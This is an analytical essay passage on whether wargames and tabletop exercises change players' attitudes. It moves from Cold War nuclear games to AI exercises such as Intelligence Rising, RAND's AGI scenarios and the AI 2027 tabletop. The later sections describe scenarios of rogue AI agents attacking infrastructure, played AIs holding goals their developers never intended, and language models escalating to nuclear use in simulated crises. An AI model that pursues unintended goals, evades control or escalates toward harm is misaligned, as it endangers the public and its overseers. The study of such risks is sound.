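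Cohn thinks the concepts mattered more than the euphemisms, because the concepts were about weapons instead of people. She quotes one article's argument that a country that struck first would end up worse off than its victim, since destroying one missile in its silo takes about two warheads. If each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles, an attacker that fires them all destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. The victim is better off by this count, although a thousand nuclear explosions have devastated its territory.

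Cohn still supported restraint, and one of the arguments that absorbed her was a new strategic case for promising never to use nuclear weapons first. But she was alarmed that she was defending restraint on military grounds and had stopped thinking about the moral ones. In effect, she had dropped K, the penalty for breaking a norm, from the escalation rule described earlier, so she would have put up less resistance to a better military argument for striking first.

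Cohn's account is weak evidence about wargames because she mostly describes lectures and conversations. She also describes the change in herself more fully than the change in anyone else. Other newcomers told her that they too had stopped noticing the language, but this may show only that they had got used to it. People's speech can also hide what they think. John Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's research at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, where scientists worried about ethics in private but each believed that the others did not.

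### Wargames as training in a way of thinking

The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi has studied the nuclear games of the 1950s and 1960s. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and she argues that simulated experience came to stand in for the real thing. She quotes Lincoln Bloomfield, who ran the games at MIT, comparing the end of a game to waking from a vivid dream. Bloomfield added that the emotional carry-over takes time to wear off, which implies that it was temporary, although Emery cites the comparison as a sign that the effects endured. A former player's reputation for having "been through" a nuclear crisis could last much longer than the emotion.

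*Politics of Play* (2024), by Aggie Hirst of King's College London, examines the revival of wargaming in the US military and draws on more than 100 hours of interviews. According to Inkstick's *War Games Part II*, Hirst conducted 73 interviews between 2017 and 2019, with designers and instructors among others. By then the armed forces were using games at levels from basic training to four-star command.

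Hirst argues that every wargame teaches its players something, even if the organisers intend it only as research. In a training game, designers set the conditions for victory so that a player has to practise what the service wants her to learn in order to win. Hirst says that people in the field have to keep cultivating players' wish to win, though they often describe it as natural. Immersion also helps to teach the lesson, because an absorbed player stops asking who wrote the rules. Hirst therefore wants players to interrupt the game to ask whose story it tells and which acts it rewards.

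Playing to win, like any rehearsal, could teach restraint as easily as aggression. Hirst's interviews are good evidence of what instructors are trying to do, but finding out whether they succeed would require testing the players. The interviewees also have professional reasons to believe that games are powerful, and Hirst reports that they treat "wargaming saves lives" as self-evident. Hirst and the people she criticises agree that games change players deeply, but neither has measured how much.

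### Two Cold War games at RAND

Emery presents the main historical evidence that repeated gaming can make professionals more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. He compares two games that rival RAND divisions developed in the mid-1950s.

The mathematicians built their game first. Players jointly managed 19 countries, traded five commodities, formed alliances and could attack with hydrogen bombs. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted to keep intuitive judgement out of the game and compared the human player to "an analogue computer". Nuclear war broke out several times. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other early on, and a third player, who controlled an invented Middle East, then occupied both.

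The social scientists considered the design ridiculous and made their own game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Players acted as governments and could try anything the referees thought feasible. A "Committee on Nature" added events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. In the fourth round, 13 people, including three senior diplomats, spent nearly all their working time on the game for a month. No government used nuclear weapons in any of the four rounds.

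W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote in 1958 that the players felt a "sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised, and Davison said they judged real foreign-policy decisions differently after the game. Emery concludes that the game's realism engaged the players' emotions and, through them, their moral intuitions.

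The players' restraint is well documented, but the moral explanation for it is an inference. Emery found no explicit moral arguments in the records of either game, and the officials in Pauly's study mostly cited retaliation, reputation and military practicality. Emery argues that if self-interest were enough to explain restraint, the mathematicians should have shown restraint in their game too.

However, the two games gave players different incentives. In the mathematicians' table of bomb damage, a country that struck first could kill 30 per cent of its target's population, while a country that had already been hit that year could kill only 15 per cent in return. For another level of attack, the table set a flat 40 per cent. Suppose a player cares only about her own population and expects retaliation if she strikes. She loses 15 per cent if she strikes first and 30 per cent if she waits and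 the enemy attacks, so she should strike if she thinks the chance of an attack is above one half. A calm player with these priorities could therefore have launched in that game and held back in the other.

The games also differed in their players, their length and whether opponents could see each other's moves, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism. RAND recorded one of the mathematicians' games in full but no longer had a machine that could play the recordings, and Emery acknowledges that he can't be certain why the mathematicians launched so readily.

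The evidence for a lasting effect is even thinner. It comes mainly from Davison, who worked in the division that invented the game and later directed a version at MIT. After that game, a student who was a staunch Democrat said that for the first time he sympathised with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state known for threatening massive nuclear retaliation. His new sympathy for Dulles doesn't necessarily mean that he had become more averse to nuclear threats. The RAND players were reluctant to fire nuclear weapons, but they thought that one of the game's most useful products was an analysis of how the United States might share these weapons with its European allies.

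Cohn and Emery could both be right, because someone may grow used to nuclear war by talking about it and still feel its horror when she has to order an attack in a game. But an analyst who plays one realistic game a year spends far more time in meetings like the ones Cohn attended.

### Who enters the work and who leaves

People who are at ease with force may choose to work with it, and people who can't bear the work may leave. If so, calm among strategists is little evidence of how the job affects people. According to Emery, the RAND analyst Jim Lipp almost vomited when he calculated that a hydrogen bomb in Europe would kill nearly two million people in the best of circumstances, and he asked to come off the project. His departure would have made the remaining team calmer on average even if none of its members had changed.

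Suppose that 100 recruits rate their readiness to use force on a ten-point scale. Half score 4 and half score 6, for an average of 5. Over ten years, 40 of the more cautious recruits leave. The remaining 60 average about 5.7. If researchers compared these veterans with a new class of recruits, the institution would seem to have made people more hawkish, even though nobody's attitude had changed. To tell whether attitudes had changed or cautious people had left, they would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

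| Explanation | New recruits compared with other people | The same individuals ten years later | Leavers compared with stayers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at ease with force choose the work | Already more at ease | No change | No difference |
| Uneasy people leave | No difference | No change | Leavers less at ease |
| The work changes people | No difference | More at ease | No difference |

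All three could operate at once. Cohn arrived as a critic, so an initial comfort with nuclear strategy can't explain why her fear declined. But she chose to stay for a year because the subject fascinated her, and a critic who found it dull or unbearable would have left after two weeks. Some newcomers now arrive forewarned. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, describes how Cohn's paper shaped her own career.

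Selection is just as much of a problem for Emery's argument. People who chose mathematics and those who chose to study foreign societies may have differed in their willingness to launch before either group played a game. No one seems to have published a ten-year comparison for wargamers like the one in the table, so the relative effects of selection and socialisation are unknown.

### What the Sigma records show

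The Sigma games on Vietnam are a good test of whether gaming changes senior officials, because some officials left written reactions to the games. The first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April, with two moves and three teams of about 15 (Hoover Institution, *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members*, 1964). McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, agreed to take part in the second game (Smith, *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*).

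The best evidence of an effect is a letter that George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote to his boss, Dean Rusk, in 1964. Ball asked why the government was considering air strikes on North Vietnam when a recent wargame had shown they would be ineffective. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that both Ball and John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. These records are much better sources than a memoir, but Ball may already have doubted the policy and cited the game because it helped his argument.

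Other officials dismissed the results. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, was among those who attacked the games as useless and biased. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, objected that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Much the same dispute had divided RAND. The historian and retired general H. R. McMaster said at the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024) that Bundy considered the results too pessimistic.

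The critics' doubts about the evidence were reasonable, even though the games' findings proved correct. Schneider and Ganz are struck that the findings stayed so consistent when the players and scenarios changed. But games that share assumptions tend to produce similar findings whether or not those assumptions are true. Jacquelyn Schneider believes that John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, played on the red team in both 1964 games, and she suggests that he and others used what they knew of a RAND study of the Viet Cong. Its researchers had interviewed about 145 defectors and captives and found that the enemy was highly motivated.

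The dates complicate this explanation, because the April game can't have relied on the finished study. Mai Elliott, who has written a history of RAND's work in Southeast Asia, told the Hoover Institution panel that RAND presented these findings after Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf resolution in August 1964.

The games anticipated events closely. In them, American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the real landing. Policy did not follow the advice that came out of the games, perhaps because President Johnson never heard it. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results reached anyone beyond McNamara. McMaster adds that Johnson wanted to win the 1964 election and then pass his domestic programme, so he favoured advisers who offered him a way to avoid choosing between war and withdrawal.

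This resistance also occurred outside games. Ford, in *The US Decision to Go Big*, published by the CIA, observes that officials sometimes resist unwelcome intelligence more strongly as they become more committed to a policy. By July 1965, when American troops were already fighting, the players in one Sigma game ranged from lieutenant colonels to major generals, and senior officials discussed a video summary afterwards (Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*). These officials may have been less affected than the players, like the people who only watched the racing games.

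### What people remember of Proud Prophet

In *The Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken says that the wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people. He credits this single game with ending US officials' enthusiasm for limited nuclear strikes.

The Hoover Institution's archival record confirms that the National Defense University ran the game in June 1983, with participants from the State Department, the CIA and many of the main military commands. Each service chief nominated an officer. The organisers built the scenario partly around questions that interested Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary. These details don't show what Weinberger believed before or after the game.

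In March 1982, before the game, Weinberger signed a planning document that embraced "protracted nuclear war", and in May President Reagan approved a directive to develop the ability to sustain one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*. Officials who thought such a war was manageable would have had a lot to learn from a game that ended in catastrophe.

But other experiences in those years could also have changed minds. Reagan's aides worried that he knew too little about the nuclear war plan, so they arranged a briefing for him in February 1982, and he took part in a nuclear command exercise called Ivy League that year (National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*). Minutes from December 1984 record the president's goal as the total elimination of nuclear weapons, according to War on the Rocks. He may have held that view regardless of what happened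 at the National Defense University.

Karber directed the strategy group behind Proud Prophet, so he has an interest in its reputation. People who remember a dramatic game also tend to connect it with whatever happened next. A note from the summer of 1983 in which Weinberger explained what he had changed his mind about would be stronger evidence than several recollections from decades later.

### Designers and adjudicators

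Players go through a scenario once. Its designer may spend months on it and then, like facilitators of AI exercises, watch twenty different teams play it. The first simulated attack may shock each new team, but the designer knows it's coming. She may become numb to it, or more worried as one capable team after another fails to prevent it. Researchers don't seem to have measured which is more common.

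A member of a control team may mistake her own rules for evidence. Suppose she thinks that an opponent would give way to a blockade 70 per cent of the time, and is as sure of this as if she had seen ten real crises. She uses these odds in twenty games, and the opponent gives way in fourteen. If she treats the games as real cases, her estimate stays at 70 per cent, but she becomes as sure of it as if she had seen thirty real crises. The standard deviation of her estimate falls from about 14 percentage points to 8, even though the games gave her no evidence about any real opponent.

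Adjudicators who rely on judgement instead of dice can make the same mistake without noticing that they have set any odds. The social scientists at RAND made a similar complaint about their rivals' game, saying that its rules hid judgement rather than removing it. Helmer replied that the game had never aimed at detailed realism, and that playing it had raised hopes for a useful model of international politics.

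Designers can learn from repeated games if their questions are about the players. If eighteen of twenty teams misread a defensive move as preparation for an attack, that is evidence of how such people interpret such moves, but not of whether the attack they feared would have come. Replaying a decision can also make designers less certain. The rules of the social scientists' game allowed referees to return to an earlier move and try a different sequence, so they could see how much depended on one choice.

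Stephen Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, argued in 2013 that adjudicators are in effect players, and that researchers should study their decisions too. Organisers rarely record why the control team ruled as it did, so few could study those decisions afterwards. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, considers every wargame a form of research, whatever people call it, and wants the profession to examine what kind of knowledge wargames produce. Progress has been slow. *Wargaming Research*, which proposes a programme to do this, says organisations have spent tens of millions of dollars a year on wargames for decades, yet many professionals still regard the work as an art that nobody can evaluate systematically. Designers who believe this have little reason to check their own assumptions.

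### Sponsors and the use of results

The sponsor commissions the game and usually chooses its question. Downes-Martin listed sponsors, players and the organiser's own boss among the people who can spoil a game by putting pressure on it. *Forging Wargamers* (2022), a book on wargaming education, warns that ill-informed sponsors lead to poorly scoped games.

Schneider says in the PolicyEd explainer that organisations have changed games' rules to influence results and leaked results that helped their cause. An organisation can also mislead people without changing the rules, by choosing which results to publicise. If it runs four games and each has an even chance of supporting its favourite weapon, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will. An official who hears only about that game will overestimate the case for the weapon, even though every player acted honestly.

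Sponsors may also persuade themselves through the games they commission. In *Force Design 2030*, a plan to restructure the US Marine Corps, its commandant wrote in 2020 that wargames had "helped shape my conclusion" that modest improvements to existing forces would not be enough (*From the Editors* (2021)). Because he wrote this at the time, it is better evidence than most recollections. But the games concerned how to equip the Marines, and his statement doesn't show whether they affected his views on when to fight. He was also defending a controversial reform, which gave him good reason to mention evidence that supported it.

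The people who prepare officials for a crisis can also misinform them. According to the National Security Archive, the outline of Reagan's 1982 briefing included options that military leaders had already dismissed, such as sparing enemy capitals. A president who believed he could limit a nuclear war in this way might have underestimated the danger of starting one, even though his attitude to risk had not changed. He could not have discovered the mistake until he gave the order.

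Regnier argues that research on players misses much of wargaming's influence, which also works through networks of people, technologies and practices that can make military deployment more likely. The spread of RAND's political game illustrates how such networks form. Its inventors presented it at Yale, Princeton and West Point, and a diplomat who had played it recommended it to the State Department for training. *Political Gaming* (1959), a US Army War College paper, reported that November that service schools were experimenting with it, though some people still found it odd for grown men to play games. An institution can adopt a game's assumptions in this way even if each player's attitudes change very little.

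Military colleges assess officers who play wargames, but the policy Kuehn (2021) describes focuses on whether students have mastered the intended lessons. Adjudicators and sponsors receive even less scrutiny, and there seem to be no published before-and-after surveys of either group. A simple survey would ask control team members, before and after a series of games, how often real opponents give way to a blockade and how sure they are of their answer.

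## Exercises on AI races, misuse and loss of control

No government has yet faced the crises that AI exercises portray, such as a race to build machines that outperform people at almost everything, or AI agents that take over factories and water systems. Designers therefore have less evidence to work from than they would for a game about a blockade. They have to invent the technology as well as the politics, and most players have no experience to check either against. Players without settled views may be easier to influence, for better or worse. Organisers have published a good deal about what players do in these exercises, but very little about whether their attitudes change.

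### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented of these exercises began with a three-person role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017, which "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a web page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher who took part, developed the idea into a game with colleagues. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

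Players form four teams, usually representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and decides which AI research to pay for. It doesn't know what the other teams are choosing, and it can keep its own choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, using judgement, dice and scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Research gradually leads to AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A game takes about four hours. Its creators call it a tabletop exercise, but it is also a wargame because it has opponents and consequences.

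Most games had eight to twelve players. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, and many students. Five larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already work on risks from AI. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or policy or were training to do so.

In multiple games, teams hacked one another to steal research, and companies urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves until late in play. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked to stop the leader. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories.

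At least one team advocated for AI safety in almost every game. Yet Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team with the most advanced AI ever delayed deploying it because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Players sometimes paused development before that point, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one defected, which can happen often even when most teams keep their word. If each of four teams independently had a 30 per cent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in 76 per cent of games.

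### RAND's "Day After" exercises

Players have less time and less control in RAND's exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour format in which ten to sixteen people advise the US president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the runs it describes, the players acted as cabinet-level security officials, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. After the group recommends a response, a second turn introduces new developments, which usually make the crisis worse.

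The organisers write both turns in advance, and nobody plays the enemy. A player who recommends an air strike therefore doesn't see whether it succeeds or provokes retaliation. If these exercises change players' views, the cause is more likely to be the scenario or the discussion than seeing the results of their decisions.

RAND designed the format to be easy to repeat. Girven, a team member, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. The total has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

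Participants' recommendations often depended on whom they blamed. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who is behind it. The four runs had 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Participants said an attack by China would be an act of war, requiring a forceful response to deter further moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, while an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to stop it from spreading. They also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses.

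In the second turn, the players learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack. All four groups then considered cooperation with China vital. They also wanted to strike back at the AI, and their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A player who had wanted to confront China an hour earlier may have been just as hawkish now, and changed her recommendation because she had learned who the attacker was.

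RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In a scenario about domestic unrest, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, also struggled to tell protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond.

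*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the technology-race scenario, in which players' responses depended most on their assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Players first learn that China has launched a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those more worried about AGI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

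If a game convinced an official that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world, she might recommend much riskier policies even if her appetite for risk stayed the same. In the escalation rule described earlier, the prize G would have grown. If the game instead convinced her that AGI was uncontrollable, it could make her recommend more cautious policies.

In the misuse scenarios, players instead have to decide whether to restrict a useful technology to stop people from abusing it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the groups that wanted the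 weapons. The capability they most wanted was better surveillance for new diseases.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government has publicly funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against the developer, the cabinet would have to admit its own failure and damage a national asset. In the second turn, an equally capable rival model appears with open weights that anyone can download and run, so pressure on one company no longer solves the problem.

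The officials spent time debating whether they were in a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for declaring one. The exercises could have changed how readily officials would act against a domestic company without changing their views on military force. A militant-assertiveness scale designed for conflicts between states would not detect such a change.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

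The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built an exercise in which players act out rapid AI progress month by month. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, advertises a version that starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and programs as well as the company's best engineers. Participants play the US government, China, the press, and the company's leadership and safety team, among other roles. In some versions, the person playing the AI draws its goals from a set that includes ones its developers never intended.

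The exercise is closely connected to the group's forecasting. Roughly 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, the group's best-known scenario, according to an online teaching guide to it. People who play the exercise now start from a similar story. If the opening pushed early players towards a choice, that choice could have entered the forecast and then shaped the opening for later players.

Other groups have adapted the format. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour, four-round version for animal advocates, starting from a scenario that its organisers call amateur. Nineteen leaders of the movement played it in Warsaw in September 2025. Moves by the great powers and threats to the food supply repeatedly took priority over animal welfare. The players may have learned something about politics in a crisis, but the result also depended on how much geopolitical trouble the organisers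 had put into the scenario.

### Recommendations are not changed minds

RAND's reports mainly record what players thought should be done. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, notetakers listed the questions that divided the group and the capabilities and plans that players wanted. One request was for a private channel to China about rogue AI. Some participants may have thought of this during the exercise, while others may have wanted it for years. Readers can't tell which from notes on a group discussion, and the notes contain little about people who kept quiet.

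At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asked players to reconsider their initial responses. Players could then say they regretted a decision, but they would be judging it with information they had lacked when they made it. Girven describes the purpose of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". They were not designed to measure changes in players' general views.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising go further, reporting that "big changes in players' beliefs are possible". They thought that playing made radical change from AI seem like a normal subject for professional discussion, made players more aware of rivals' motives, and helped people who arrived with confident forecasts appreciate how uncertain the future was. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that these are impressions from talking to players during and just after games.

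Some of the observed changes in players' concerns may have lasted only as long as the game. In the early turns, players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they worried more about catastrophe. But the AI in the game had become far more powerful by then, so a sensible player would have shifted her attention even if her view of real AI had not changed.

Better evidence may exist, as CSER says the organisers survey players before and after the exercise and promises publications "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2024 preprint listed an evaluation by Mani and others as forthcoming. No results seem to have appeared by December 2026. For now, the main evidence is the recollection of three people who helped create the game and completed written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Clients paid for about half the games, which gives the organisers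 another reason to believe in their value, although the facilitators often worked without a fee.

The organisers hope to make the risks of advanced AI feel more plausible. When the results appear, it will be important to know what players want to do about any new fears. A player who leaves more afraid of AI might support a pause, but she might also want her own country to build advanced AI first, or to sabotage a rival that is ahead. The facilitators say fear drives the losing side to attack, because it sees the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. Researchers who ask only how dangerous AI is could count that player as more cautious. They should also ask whether she would support a cyberattack on a rival's data centre, and under what circumstances.

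### What a talk can do

If the unpublished surveys show that players' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe rise by six percentage points, that would be weak evidence that playing has an effect of its own. The average estimate rose by about that much among the 89 people surveyed before and after the Harvard event on AI extinction risk described earlier, where no one played a role or made a decision. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

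The Harvard survey had no comparison group either, and Soares was one of the two people who reported the results. But it shows that such a rise can appear in a before-and-after survey without a game. A study of Intelligence Rising therefore needs an active control, such as a talk and discussion of the same length on the same dangers.

Comparing a game with a talk would require many more people than studying the game alone. Suppose the game raises estimates by eight points and the talk by six, and the changes in individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. With the usual 80 per cent power, researchers could detect the game's effect with about 55 people in each group if the control group did nothing. To detect the two-point difference between the game and the talk, they would need about 880 in each group, or roughly 90 games with the typical 8 to 12 players per session. They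 would need still more people because teammates influence one another.

How much the players already knew would matter too. Kestin and Soares found that estimates rose by an average of 12 points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, but by three points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Most games of Intelligence Rising have included people who had heard a great deal about it, so a small average change might mean only that players already knew the arguments. The Harvard audience's estimates were also unusually high before the talk, with a median of about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

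Changes in confidence might distinguish the effects of games from those of talks more clearly than changes in risk estimates. The Harvard audience's average confidence in its estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and rose most among newcomers. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, however, think their game makes people less certain. If a randomised study found that players became less confident while people who attended a talk became more confident, it would show that playing has a distinctive effect, even if both groups ended with the same average estimate of the risk.

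### Can a game confirm its designers' fears?

Intelligence Rising's stated purposes are to explore plausible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. These can conflict, because designers who want to raise awareness may choose rules that make the dangers easy to see. If players then run into those dangers, the exercise has raised awareness, but the designers have not learned how likely the dangers are.

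The facilitators nevertheless write that their concerns about a real AI race, and particularly about a military conflict over AI, have "grown significantly" as a result of running the games. They have also become more accepting of China winning the race, provided that an agreement protects the independence of Western countries. They may be treating their own assumptions as evidence, like the adjudicator who becomes surer of her odds after using them in twenty games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the rules in enough detail to show how this could happen.

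| What the facilitators observed | A rule or ruling that made it likely |
|---|---|
| Companies' progress outpaces governments' ability to control it | Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early |
| Races often end badly | Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls dice for its safety, and one failure spoils the ending |
| Governments can nationalise AI companies more easily in China than in the US | The US team may have to pass extra checks that represent Congress or the courts |
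| American elections disrupt long-term AI policy | The US team faces an election every second turn, and dice help to decide it |
| The world becomes less stable as AI advances | Problems that players fail to address reduce a stability score |

The safety roll has the largest effect. Suppose each team has a 70 per cent chance of passing it. The chance of a safe ending is then 70 per cent if one team deploys its AI, 49 per cent if two do and 34 per cent if three do, even if players behave no differently. The games can't test whether several hasty projects are more dangerous than one, though that may well be true and would be a reason to adopt the rule.

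People who hear about the results second-hand may miss this distinction. Axios reported in March 2025 that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition (Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*). Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios he would like members of the Trump administration to play, to help them "realize that there has to be some sort of coordination". *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's briefing slides for players, describes the game's dynamics as "representative of the future of AI tech development". Players who believe this at the start have less reason to ask later whether a bad ending reflected real-world dynamics or dice rolls.

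RAND's exercises can create the same confusion. One takeaway in the report on domestic unrest is that hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. The players may be right, but they were explaining the success of a campaign that the organisers had written.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who created Intelligence Rising, have answered much of this objection themselves. They write that the facilitators, who also designed the game, are "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They ask readers to bear this in mind, and want other teams to develop their own games so that researchers can compare the results. To make the study less subjective, a colleague who had not run the games led the review, and each facilitator wrote down answers before the group discussed them. Writing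 the answers first should have reduced the facilitators' influence on one another that day, but they had already been sharing lessons for years.

They also defend the games as a way to explore the future, because players can attempt any policy and many know the field well, which makes their actions more realistic. That expertise is a good reason to take the players' moves seriously, but it doesn't make the facilitator's rulings on those moves more accurate. The organisers also found many of the players by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, so they were a selected group. The research on group polarisation suggests that people who arrive worried may leave more worried just from talking to one another.

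The game's pace is easier to defend. The creators made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would consider the possibility, and real progress turned out to be closer to the game than to their forecasts. A designer can therefore exaggerate and still teach players something true. However, this doesn't show that the game is also accurate about how often a race leads to war.

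The most informative results are the ones that players could have prevented. No team delayed deployment for safety when the facilitator offered the choice, and this was not a result of the dice. It is evidence of how people who know a lot about AI behave in this game, but they knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, and they had objectives to meet before the session ended. The evidence about real races would be stronger if players made the same choice in a game designed by people who think the danger is exaggerated.

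## How design choices in an AI exercise may push players towards or away from risk

A designer who thought the danger from AI was exaggerated would probably score the teams differently, offer them other options and set lower odds of disaster than one who took it seriously. Nobody seems to have run the same AI exercise under both sets of rules. Most of the evidence on such choices comes from imaginary nuclear crises, and much of it is about games between language models, with no human players. A rule that changes how a language model plays may have no effect on officials.

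### Objectives and victory conditions

Telling players to win probably makes them more willing to escalate. The most direct test used AI players and was described in a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks. It had three versions of a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first, the players set their own aims, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the organisers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

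The new objective was apparently the only change between the second version and the third, so it is the most likely cause. But the organisers ran each version only a few times and tried only one instruction. Telling Red to find a settlement both sides could accept might have calmed the crisis further.

The organisers had expected more escalation because of earlier studies. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated nuclear crises in which three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played against one another or against copies of themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one made strategic nuclear threats, such as threatening major cities, in 76 per cent.

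The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the state that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Deaths played no part in the victory conditions. A model playing to win therefore had a reason to escalate further than its opponent, whatever its general disposition.

Panda and Reddie's alternative explanation is that language models learn from what people have published, and the classic works on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve far more than how to end a war. The two explanations are compatible, since an order to win may lead a model to draw on that literature. The War on the Rocks organisers acknowledge that their players, unlike Payne's, had no set goals at first and could attempt any move instead of choosing from a list. Running games with and without set goals, and trying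 both free and listed moves in each case, would show which difference matters. Using AI players would make these games cheap to run.

It would still be a test of AI players, which Panda and Reddie consider poor evidence about people. The War on the Rocks article replies that the models are worth studying too, because people and AI systems may make future decisions together. That is a good reason to study the advice models give, but it doesn't show that an objective would have the same effect on a human team.

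Even an instruction that mentions restraint can have unexpected effects on a model. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They also had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same crisis. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. When the researchers added these priorities to the models' briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. The priorities made no significant difference in the second half of the game. All the human teams received the priorities, so we cannot tell from this study how they affected people.

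The closest evidence about people comes from the racing games described earlier, where players rewarded for reckless driving took more risks afterwards. An AI exercise that gives points only for arriving first might likewise affect players' risk-taking after it ends, but nobody has tested this.

Under the escalation rule, a winner-takes-all objective pushes players strongly towards escalation because it raises S, the loss a player feels at being beaten. With the earlier values, if S is zero, a competitive player needs a 90 per cent chance that the opponent will back down before she should escalate. If S is 20, she needs only a 50 per cent chance. If the rules make losing the race as bad as a failed escalation, S equals L and the threshold falls to zero, so she should escalate however unlikely she thinks the opponent is to back down.

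### Calling it a race

The word "race" suggests a finishing line, a single winner and a rival who is already running, so it may raise S before players have read the rules. No experiment seems to have tested the word in an AI exercise, but people do respond to the name of a game. In a 2004 study by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross, about two-thirds of players cooperated when a game was called the Community Game, compared with about a third when the same game was called the Wall Street Game.

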